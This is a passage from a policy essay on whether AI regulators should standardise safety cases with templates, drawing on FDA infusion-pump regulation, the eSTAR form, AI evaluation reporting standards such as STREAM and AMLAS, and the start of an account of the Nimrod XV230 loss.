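However, saving developers money is a weaker reason for a template in frontier AI than in medical devices. A small pump manufacturer may have no one who can write a good safety argument, but Buhl and colleagues expect frontier developers to be wealthy enough to bear the cost. The main reason for an AI template would therefore have to be that it helps reviewers.

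They also suggest that lobbying may influence rule-making more easily than the review of individual safety cases, though a reviewer who relies on judgement has more room to do favours. Developers would have a strong interest in the wording of a template. If they joined the committee that wrote it, as Wassyng and colleagues want manufacturers to do, they would help write the argument that the regulator later used to judge them.

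### Objections to safety cases in general

Leveson objects to safety cases in general, so her criticism does not support free-form ones. When she advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people thought that safety cases would solve all the problems, as she recalled in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list. She began to study the subject in depth, and in her 2011 paper she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. A firm arguing that its own system is safe is at obvious risk of this. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that producing a safety case without such bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

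Leveson's own remedy is closer to prescription. In the mailing-list discussion, Leveson wrote that a firm required to follow a specific process does not select what to tell the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. That is too strong, because a pump manufacturer that must run static analysis still decides which warnings to dismiss, and engineers who are confident in their code will probably dismiss more of them. But a required process does take some choices away from the firm. A developer without a template chooses the claims, the argument and the standard of evidence, which leaves more room for bias than filling in a template whose acceptance criteria someone else wrote in advance.

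The next day Leveson added a different worry, that regulators were starting to set goals before engineers had the techniques to tell whether a system met them. Reviewers cannot make up for inadequate methods of analysis. AI faces this difficulty under every option. If nobody knows which test would show that a model is safe, the developer cannot supply convincing evidence and the regulator cannot write a good acceptance criterion. Wilkinson makes the related point that prescriptive rules amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

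Wilkinson replies that the regulator must counter confirmation bias by challenging the safety case rigorously, as he says the offshore regulators in Britain and Australia do. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gave no source for it. Wilkinson had a stake in the debate. He had helped develop the British offshore regime and had been the main architect of Australia's offshore safety authority, and he was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. His reply depends on a capable regulator, and he thought that American regulators had lower status and pay, at least in the past. An understaffed AI regulator would struggle to challenge safety cases that rigorously.

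A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, another discussion on the same mailing list, thought writing down the reasons for believing a system safe, whatever they were, should help counter bias. They conceded that Leveson had a point, because so many firms apply goal-based standards only after the fact. Hawkins designed the pauses in his method partly in response to the same criticism. A firm could also use the pauses with a template, provided it was willing to reject the template's reasoning.

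Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar concern about the people who would write safety cases at AI companies. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he expects the task to have "bad epistemic effects", making researchers think less clearly because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. He thinks a company very likely wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible. He would prefer a risk report, which collects evidence for and against danger, describes incidents, includes interviews with employees, and need not reach a verdict.

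Greenblatt also considers the objection that developers should have to prove safety before going ahead. If evidence is scarce, a failed safety case suggests that the company should pause, whereas a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to trigger strong action. He would still let a developer include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

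A commenter on the Redwood Research blog doubted that calling the document a risk report would make researchers much more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt differently, saying that in established practice the developer should be gathering evidence about risk throughout development anyway. This is a reasonable defence of a good safety case, but it does not remove the pressure to write a favourable one.

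Greenblatt's objection does not favour free-form safety cases over templates, because the developer argues for safety in both. Even his alternative may need some fixed structure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, argues that the 104-page document leaves out some important risks and proposes a standing section called "Risks Not Considered". A developer would have to explain each omission there instead of leaving the risk unmentioned.

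### Copying without a template

A developer that is free to write its own argument may not write a new one. After finishing a safety case for one model, it will probably adapt it for the next, changing the model's name and the test results and keeping most of the reasoning. It has good financial reasons to do so. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, describes safety cases that were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive to produce.

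Regulators can encourage this without meaning to. The Hazards Forum reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they are supposed to protect will read one. Operators are reluctant to revise them because this reopens settled questions. An operator may therefore keep an argument because the regulator once accepted it, even if it no longer describes the plant.

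So developers may reuse an argument unthinkingly with or without a template. One advantage of a firm's old safety case over a template is that somebody at the firm may once have worked out the argument for a similar system. But if that person made a mistake, it can survive in a confidential document through many later versions. A mistake in a public template could affect every developer, though outsiders would have a better chance of finding it.

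Even a company's first AI safety case may draw heavily on other people's. Feakins and colleagues note that work at the UK's AI Security Institute built directly on argument components that Clymer and colleagues had proposed. A new developer would probably look at the same examples. If it copied them, it would in effect be using a template, but one that no regulator had checked or agreed to maintain.

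Another way to help developers, Hawkins suggests, is to give them a better method for constructing an argument. A regulator could publish the method and leave developers to write the argument. It would then need to check whether they had used the method properly, because a polished document could still be a copy. The Hazards Forum suggests that a day on site with an experienced inspector might reveal more than the document does. At an AI developer, the inspector could ask the engineers why each main claim follows from the evidence and what would make them withdraw it. Engineers who had worked out the argument should be able to answer fairly easily, whoever wrote the first draft.

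## The case for publishing only parts of a template

A regulator could standardise only the material that reviewers need to compare, such as test results, and leave the developer to explain why that material shows the system to be safe. The FDA also left manufacturers some freedom when it asked for assurance cases for infusion pumps without prescribing their format.

One reason to publish only parts of a template is uncertainty about AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* says its staff are unsure how much structure suits an AI safety case, and that the crucial details will mostly depend on scientific debate about experiments. A regulator with the same uncertainty could standardise what people already agree on and wait to standardise the rest. It could publish optional argument patterns, a reporting standard for evidence, or a template for a single component of the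 safety case. Researchers or governments have already produced an example of each.

### Optional argument patterns

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides patterns for machine-learning components, such as the part of a car's software that recognises pedestrians. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as guidance only. Its six stages run from defining what the component must do for the whole system to be safe through to deploying the trained model. At the end of each stage, the developer completes a GSN pattern using the documents from that stage. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it would need changes before it could be used for a general-purpose model.

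The third stage concerns data. The developer starts with the safety requirements for the component and a blank pattern, then does four things:

1. The developer turns the safety requirements into data requirements and justifies them in a report. These requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A car's training images might have to show the road from the height of its own camera, for example, and at all times of day.
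2. The developer collects separate data for building the model, for internal tests and for final verification, and keeps a log of decisions. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide this data from the people building it.
3. The developer checks the data against the requirements and justifies any gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Few developers could cover them all, so they have to identify what is missing and explain why this is acceptable.
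4. The developer completes the pattern, whose top claim is that the data is sufficient. Two claims support it: that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and that the data meets them. The second claim is then divided by type of requirement.

The pattern fixes the claims and the kind of evidence for each. The developer still decides what to require of the data, how much data is enough and which gaps to accept. Experts would probably disagree most about these decisions.

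*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a completed version for an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. One data requirement was that the images represent every type of pedestrian the car might meet, including children. But the team built the model using only three adult figures, and later tests found relatively many errors with children. The paper attributes these errors mainly to distant children occupying few pixels. A reviewer who knew the pattern would look under completeness for a justification for leaving children out of the development data.

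The SMIRK team's finished data argument is one sentence naming nine documents, although the paper explains the reasoning separately. The team also took its 93% accuracy target from an illustrative example in AMLAS. It checked that the target worked for its own system, but a less careful team might have copied the number without checking it.

### Reporting standards for evidence

A regulator could instead leave the argument alone and standardise how developers report their tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies already commit to testing for dangerous capabilities under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, among other schemes. STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into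 six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what scores would be evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question with its answer.
- **Test construction and grading:** how many questions there are, what type they are, and how people or models grade the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and how the testers tried to bring out its full ability.
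- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people performed on the test, or why a human comparison was unsuitable and what the developer used instead.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions about the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

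A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by making the criteria specific. For instance, they ask whether a report describes the question writers' experience in the field, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed.

STREAM places almost no limits on how developers reason. A report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

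*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of why these details matter. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. When the test's designers later used a harder version that requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. STREAM doesn't specify which version a developer must use, but a report that follows it has to mention any departure from the test's standard method.

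Reed and colleagues scored the spring 2025 reports for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria in total because some are alternatives. Eight were met fully by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, even partly. The reporting on individual tests scored much lower than this combined total. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

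None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of what results would have changed the conclusion. A sample question should be among the easier of these to supply. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends including one with any hazardous details removed.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores show that reporting was inconsistent in early 2025, but not whether a published standard improves it.

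### A template for one component

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a template for one part of a safety case, the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes the template as a list of concrete questions based on a five-step process.

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also identify the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
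2. It lists its safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. It documents evidence that they work, perhaps from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat them. Third parties should gather this evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways to get around the safeguards).
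5. It argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient, ideally shares the argument with relevant third parties for criticism, and may publish a redacted version.

These steps fix the topics and their order, while the developer supplies the argument. But the developer also sets its own requirements at the start, so it could make the last step easy by setting weak ones.

The AI Security Institute has separately published an example of how to complete the argument. In Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much that extra effort would reduce real misuse. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the risk, for instance by paying people to report jailbreaks. In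 *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the Institute's staff present this as one possible route and expect developers to adapt it.

If regulators keep the worked example separate from the questions, a developer can see what a complete argument looks like without having to adopt it. But two developers with identical red-teaming results could still make different assumptions about how easily attackers give up, and so reach different estimates of the risk.

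### How optional templates become expected

A regulator could apply a "comply or explain" rule to any of these partial templates, which would let a developer depart from the template if it gave a reason. AMLAS and STREAM already include small versions of this rule. Under AMLAS, a developer can leave a gap in its data if it justifies the gap, and under STREAM, it can withhold sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

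The rule's effect depends on how readily reviewers accept explanations. If they accept every one, developers can skip whatever is inconvenient, but if they hardly ever accept one, the template is compulsory in practice.

This can happen even when nobody has to explain anything, because a developer that wants a quick decision has a reason to supply whatever reviewers are used to seeing. The SMIRK team did something a little like this when it required its data to contain both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without pedestrians. Training this kind of model usually satisfies the requirement automatically, because the parts of each image outside the labelled pedestrian count as negative examples. According to the paper, the team included the requirement mainly to match earlier research and to pre-empt questions from safety assessors. This is only one harmless line in one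 safety case, but the same motive could lead a developer to include a whole section that it considers pointless.

Outsiders can also apply a standard to companies that never adopted it, as Reed and colleagues did by scoring reports that predated STREAM. A company with a low public score has a reason to add the missing items whether or not it finds them useful.

Legislators can go further and write voluntary documents into law. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in reporting requirements.

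Even guidance without a fixed list of tests may not stay flexible. The US standards agency NIST left such a list out of its draft evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, because AI systems and their risks vary widely. Marks (2026), a compliance consultant, still warned companies against turning the framework into their next checklist. A regulator that wants a template to remain optional would probably have to approve some good safety cases that don't use it, and make sure other developers hear about them.

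### Objections from both sides

Supporters of a full template can object that standard evidence does not make safety cases comparable. Suppose two developers report the same virology score in the same format. One argues that the score is too low for the model to help an attacker, while the other admits that the model could help but relies on safeguards to prevent this. The reviewer can easily compare the scores but must still assess two unrelated arguments.

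The evidence about safeguards is also hard to compare. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends shared benchmarks, standard reporting of how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and separate assessments for each major way of deploying a model. Asking every developer the same questions would not make their answers comparable without common measurements like these.

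This matters less if the regulator only has to decide whether each model is safe enough, because it can then cope with different arguments. But its reviewers would not get the repeated practice with a single argument that Wassyng and colleagues wanted them to have.

People who want developers to write their own arguments make the opposite objection, that even a list of headings steers developers' attention. The objection could apply to both the AI Security Institute's template and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that lists topics for a safety case to address. The Institute's process does not cover security against model theft. That is a reasonable limit for a document about misuse safeguards, but a developer could answer every question without considering that someone who stole the model might remove them.

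STREAM could have a similar effect because it covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. A developer with little time might concentrate on the tests that outsiders can score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting results from different sources in a common format, acknowledges that a unified reporting system could crowd out other ways of documenting evidence. The risk is probably smaller than with a full template, since developers still have to write the argument and may notice gaps as they do.

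## Does a common form help reviewers? Evidence from medical devices

When FDA asked for safety cases for infusion pumps, it gave manufacturers a common list of hazards but let them decide how to present the argument. It later required most device manufacturers to apply through a single electronic form, which standardises the documents but not the reasoning in them.

These pumps reach the American market through a 510(k) application, in which the manufacturer has to show that its pump is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The pump's safety case therefore supports a comparative claim, which FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) describes as the pump being "comparably safe" for its intended use.

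### Why FDA wanted safety cases

Between 2005 and 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them for faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) found these problems across manufacturers and types of pump. One pump's software sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and some pumps reportedly caught fire.

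FDA had dealt with these failures case by case, but many of the problems kept coming back. It blamed many of them on poor design and engineering. In April 2010 it published draft guidance that asked manufacturers to explain how they had reduced the risks. It planned to turn the draft into a regulation close to a "comply or explain" rule, under which manufacturers would have to follow the recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent.

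Industry speakers at an FDA workshop accepted that stricter requirements might reduce recalls but warned that they could also delay safer pumps, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*. Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that by August 2010 FDA was describing the first safety cases as not particularly successful. Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed the pumps, also said that having to prepare safety cases was slowing down applications, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. FDA's comments are officials' impressions rather than measurements, and manufacturers would probably have struggled at first with any new kind of document.

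FDA issued the final guidance in December 2014. It had adopted most of the recommendations it received on the draft, according to its Federal Register notice. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

### What the guidance standardised

FDA names four hazards that every pump's safety case should address:

| Hazard | What it covers |
|---|---|
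| Infusion delivery error | The pump delivers the intended drug in the wrong dose or volume, at the wrong time, to the wrong patient or to the wrong part of the body. |
| Incorrect therapy | The patient doesn't get the intended drug because someone selected the wrong substance. |
| Biological or chemical contamination | The patient or a member of staff comes into contact with a substance by accident, or reacts badly to the intended one. |
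| Traumatic injury | The pump causes burns, cuts, electric shocks, air bubbles in the bloodstream or similar injuries. |

Eight more tables give examples of possible causes of these hazards, grouped as operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological and chemical, and use-related. The software table lists buffer overflows as a cause of runtime errors, so a manufacturer that worked through it would arrive at something like the static-analysis claim. The table on use includes children, pets and vermin damaging the pump, and users bypassing the dose limits so often that they stop paying attention to them.

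FDA presents these tables as an example of how to do the analysis and expects manufacturers to look for other hazards. It also gives them twelve broad topics to consider, such as maintenance, predictable misuse, and intentional or unintentional security breaches. A manufacturer whose pump took instructions from a phone app would find no row about commands from a stranger's phone, but the topic of security breaches should at least prompt it to consider that risk. Broad topics like this partly answer the objection that a published list leads readers to overlook hazards its writers did not foresee.

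FDA also gives advice on the argument, which it says comes from its experience of reviewing safety cases:

- The manufacturer should argue separately that its hazard analysis is complete. Engineers often call this second argument a "confidence case".
- For a complex pump, it may help to have separate arguments about software, reliability and human factors (how people use the device).
- The manufacturer should justify its criteria for deciding that a safety control is good enough.
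- It should be possible to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control, and every control to evidence that it works in the finished pump.

This advice gives some idea of what reviewers had found missing. It covers much of what Wassyng and colleagues wanted in their template, but the manufacturer has to supply the reasoning and the acceptance criteria.

FDA declined to prescribe a format or style of presentation. It noted that common formats exist, and recommended that manufacturers who use their own format include an executive summary to help reviewers navigate it. So FDA recognised that unfamiliar formats make a reviewer's job harder, but thought a summary was enough.

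FDA encourages pump manufacturers to borrow high-level patterns and learn from earlier safety cases, provided they check that the borrowed material applies to their pump. But it wants every newly developed device to have its own safety case, because the argument depends on that device's requirements, hazards and design. It also wants manufacturers to write the safety case while they develop the pump, when it is cheaper to change an unsafe design.

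Shared names for hazards may help reviewers even when the arguments differ. FDA's reviewers use data from pumps already on the market to check whether the arguments in a safety case are valid. If hospitals report that a similar pump has been delivering too much of a drug, the reviewer knows to look under "infusion delivery error" in the new pump's safety case and can check whether the manufacturer dealt with the cause that hospitals encountered.

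### How much work a safety case takes

US agencies have to estimate how long people will spend supplying the information they ask for, so FDA had to estimate how long it takes to write a safety case. Its first estimate allowed one hour for each of the 56 hazards listed in the draft guidance, or 56 hours in total.

One commenter replied that an hour per hazard was far too little, since manufacturers have to re-evaluate each hazard at several stages of development. The commenter also said the time was hard to estimate without specific guidance on what the reports should contain. In 2013 FDA doubled its estimate to 112 hours and received two more comments. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014) summarises both. One came from someone who had built a template for infusion pump safety cases and informally surveyed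 manufacturers about the effort involved. The other gave a figure for an experienced team.

| Source | Estimate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2010 | One hour per hazard | 56 |
| FDA, 2013 | Two hours per hazard | 112 |
| Commenter, for an experienced team | Ten hours per hazard | 560 |
| Survey of manufacturers, average | 12.83 person-months | About 2,050 |
| Survey of manufacturers, highest answer | 36 person-months | 5,760 |

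The last two rows assume 160 working hours in a month, because the survey gave no conversion. FDA cited this omission when it declined to use the survey, and also complained that the commenter had not explained the method. FDA was right to be wary of an informal survey, but the missing conversion cannot explain the gap between the survey and FDA's estimate. Even at 100 hours a month, the average would be 1,283 hours, more than eleven times that estimate.

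FDA also objected, more convincingly, that the commenter's 560 hours included work manufacturers already have to do under other rules, such as gathering data from every part of product development and having different departments review it. FDA counts that work in a separate estimate and did not want to count it twice. It had also spent two years helping to create argument structures for safety cases, and found that much of the effort went into identifying hazards and finding effective ways to control them, which manufacturers must do anyway.

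FDA was therefore measuring the work the safety case added, while the commenters seem to have counted everything that went into it. Both could be roughly right. If so, a template would save less than its supporters might hope, because it could shorten constructing and writing the argument but not the search for hazards or the testing of controls. The Federal Register notice says that preparing a safety case would take a significant number of hours even with a template like the commenter's.

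FDA's distinction works best for manufacturers that were already doing the required analysis well. A firm with a poor hazard analysis might need hundreds of extra hours to write a convincing safety case, but much of that time would go into work it should already have done. FDA started the initiative because it thought many pumps were badly designed, so it presumably wanted some of this extra work.

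In its supporting statement, FDA estimates the cost at $65 an hour, or $7,280 per safety case. At the same rate, 560 hours would cost $36,400, and the average number of hours in the survey would cost about $133,000. FDA based the hourly rate on the wages of marketing managers and lawyers. That rate might suit a document that someone assembles after the engineers have finished, but it fits badly with FDA's advice to develop the safety case alongside the pump.

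The dispute ended without a better estimate. FDA proposed renewing its estimate in March 2017, then withdrew the proposal in August after receiving comments. It had decided that its general estimate for 510(k) applications already included the work, according to FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017). The guidance stayed in force.

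### What happened in the trial

FDA tried out safety cases on 30 applications that manufacturers submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. Manufacturers took longer to answer FDA's questions, but FDA's own review time did not change significantly.

These results are encouraging, but FDA's summary does not include the size of any effect or specify what FDA compared the 30 applications with. FDA did not announce that it would evaluate safety cases until January 2011, about nine months after the trial period began, so it may not have planned the comparison in advance.

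The trial also included far fewer applications than expected. FDA had been receiving about 31 infusion pump applications a year, or about 72 over the trial's 28 months. Either the trial left out many applications or manufacturers submitted far fewer than usual. Chapman's remark that safety cases were slowing applications makes the second explanation plausible. If less capable firms waited while better ones went ahead, the proportion of successful applications could have risen even if safety cases did not help reviewers.

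Clearance also doesn't prove that a pump is safe. A well-organised argument might help a reviewer recognise a good pump or make a weak one look better than it is. To find out which happened, FDA would need to know how the cleared pumps performed in hospitals, but its summary gives no later figures for recalls or injuries.

Even a fall in recalls would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because FDA changed several things at about the same time. It inspected all 20 active infusion pump manufacturers that had registered by November 2011, and it re-inspected or continually monitored those with serious problems. It also offered to examine manufacturers' software before they applied, and recommended more testing where people would use the pumps. FDA says its inspection findings have improved, but the inspections themselves could have caused this.

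If reviewers examined a detailed safety argument as well as the usual material in the same time, the safety case may have made them more efficient, or they may have read each part less carefully. FDA did not plan to hire more reviewers for the extra documents, and it expected reviewers to finish within the usual time limits. The finding on review time therefore doesn't show that safety cases take no extra work to review.

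The trial also did not test whether a common form of argument works better than a free one. Manufacturers could choose their own format, so at best it compared applications with safety cases to those without. A regulator could take it as weak evidence that safety cases are workable without a full template.

Outsiders would have difficulty filling these gaps. Safety cases are part of the 510(k) application, so the usual protections for trade secrets and confidential commercial information apply to them. FDA also said in 2014 that it did not intend to tabulate or publish the results of collecting them, which loses much of the benefit of having four shared hazard names. FDA could have counted which hazards manufacturers most often handled badly and published the totals without identifying anyone.

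Some of what FDA learned did reach manufacturers in another way. The argument structures it helped create were also meant for technical reports by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes medical device standards. AAMI's TIR38 gives manufacturers guidance on safety cases. A standards body can offer worked-out structures without the regulator requiring anyone to use them, although FDA's involvement probably gave them extra weight. Two years of work on such structures also suggests that a regulator would need a good deal of staff time to produce a template.

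### A compulsory form for applications

FDA has gone much further in standardising applications as a whole. Its eSTAR form is an interactive PDF that guides the manufacturer through everything the application should contain. FDA's *eSTAR Program* describes the form as complementing the templates that reviewers use for their own assessments, so reviewers should receive the information in roughly the order they need it. FDA made eSTAR compulsory for most 510(k)s on 1 October 2023.

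The form shows only the questions relevant to the manufacturer's earlier answers. Manufacturers can attach test reports, drawings and other documents under the appropriate questions. When they have finished, a message at the top changes from "eSTAR INCOMPLETE" to "eSTAR COMPLETE", and FDA's online portal rejects any form still marked incomplete.

FDA staff then do a technical screening. An application fails if a question has no relevant attachment or if any answer is inaccurate. FDA can put a failed application on hold for up to 180 days while it waits for a replacement. It does not expect eSTAR applications to go through its older "refuse to accept" review, in which staff checked whether an application was complete enough to assess.

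Under that older review, FDA sent back almost 60% of 510(k)s at least once before it began a full review in the 2013 financial year, according to Medtech Insight's *Industry, FDA Start To Settle Into 510(k) Refuse-To-Accept Program*. The rate was already falling when that article appeared, and a decade later it was much lower, at least in some parts of FDA. The table uses FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2025) to show how many applications failed their first check in the years before and after eSTAR became compulsory for 510(k)s.

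| Type of application | 2023 | 2024 | Was eSTAR compulsory in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k)s for radiology devices | 41 of 484 (8.5%) | 12 of 460 (2.6%) | Yes |
| De Novo requests, for new types of device | 28 of 93 (30.1%) | 11 of 77 (14.3%) | No |
| Premarket approval, mostly for high-risk devices | 9 of 73 (12.3%) | 6 of 69 (8.7%) | No |

Failures fell the most proportionally in radiology, as one would expect if the form helped. But they also fell among applications that did not have to use it. FDA made eSTAR compulsory for De Novo requests only in October 2025, and it is still voluntary for premarket approval. Some of those applicants may have used the form by choice, or manufacturers may have been getting better at preparing applications. The numbers for premarket approval are too small to support much of a conclusion.

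The check also changed. The figures for 510(k)s and De Novo requests combine the old review with the new technical screening, which may be easier to pass. And because the portal rejects incomplete forms, a manufacturer that forgets a document may find out before its application enters the statistics. This helps both sides, since the manufacturer can correct the mistake at once and no reviewer has to write a letter about it. But it means that a lower failure rate does not show how much the contents of applications have improved.

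The average time to decide a 510(k) rose from 127 days in the 2023 fiscal year to 139 days in 2024, when the goal was 124, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. These totals include time that FDA spends waiting for the manufacturer. Excluding that time, FDA made 99% of its 2024 decisions within its 90-day target, so manufacturers may have caused much of the delay.

The figures do not show that eSTAR slowed anything down. The way FDA counts time may explain them. Its clock starts when it receives an acceptable application, so under the old system the days a manufacturer spent fixing an incomplete one did not count against the target. If some of those weaker applications now go straight into review, their problems would add to the measured time. This explanation is a guess, but a regulator that introduces a form should decide beforehand how to measure its effect, and keep the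 same measure afterwards.

### Why a complete application can still be unconvincing

A computer can check whether a manufacturer has attached a static analysis report, and perhaps whether the report has a date and a release number. But if the report covers an earlier release of the pump's software, the form is still complete, because the manufacturer has answered the question and attached a relevant document. A person has to notice that the release numbers differ, and then ask whether the changes since the earlier release could have introduced a new error.

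Even if the numbers matched, the reviewer would still have to judge whether the report supports the claim. FDA's technical screening does not involve this judgement. An application can pass with a single relevant attachment under a question, even if the attachment contains a bad argument.

The form also creates a risk by hiding irrelevant questions. FDA warns that a wrong answer in a drop-down menu can make the form omit later questions, and says it will check for this. A safety case template with optional branches, like the one Wassyng and colleagues propose for insulin pumps, would have the same weakness. If a manufacturer wrongly decided that a branch did not apply, the rest of its safety case could look complete. Reviewers would need to check the choice of branches before reading the arguments.

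eSTAR is still useful, because reviewers who know they have all the documents can spend more time on the reasoning. A regulator of frontier AI could copy this part fairly easily, with a form that requires the model's version, the safeguards active during testing, the full test results and the safety case itself. FDA's two policies already work together in this way, since a pump manufacturer submits its 510(k) through eSTAR and can include a safety case in any format.

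It is still unclear whether reviewers would also find more mistakes if every safety case had the same argument. Sujan and colleagues found a gap in the evidence for safety cases generally, and FDA's trial is too poorly documented to fill it. To test templates specifically, researchers could write up the evidence for one pump as both a completed template and a free-form safety case, with the same mistakes hidden in each. They could then give the two versions to different groups of experienced reviewers and compare how many mistakes each group found and how long it took.

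England's NHS might be a good place to try this. Its standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to write a clinical safety case, and the NHS publishes templates for the documents. Researchers could start with real reports, remove the confidential details and add the mistakes.

Reviewers used to a template would probably be quick to spot a missing test result or an empty section. They might be slower to notice that the template's reasoning does not apply to the product in front of them, because they have accepted that reasoning many times. An experiment that included only missing material as mistakes would make templates look better than they are.

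## Does a required document become paperwork? Evidence from defence

Britain's Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. By 2005 it had one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the fire hazard involved, as H73, but nobody had assessed it properly.

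The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, to investigate. The government published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, three years after the accident. In its executive summary, reposted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The Review made "paper safety" a familiar complaint, but it is evidence against templates only if a template, or something like one, helped cause the failure.

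### How the Nimrod's safety case went wrong

Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts the loss of the aircraft XV230 in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in the air, the crew had two warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. They could not reach the burning part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression system. A Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the fire warning.

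Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air. Engineers created this danger in three steps. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system that drew on it in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. An inspector looking for broken parts could easily miss a danger caused by two working systems being too close together. A safety case ought to be good at catching this sort of danger, because its writers have to consider the whole aircraft.

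BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

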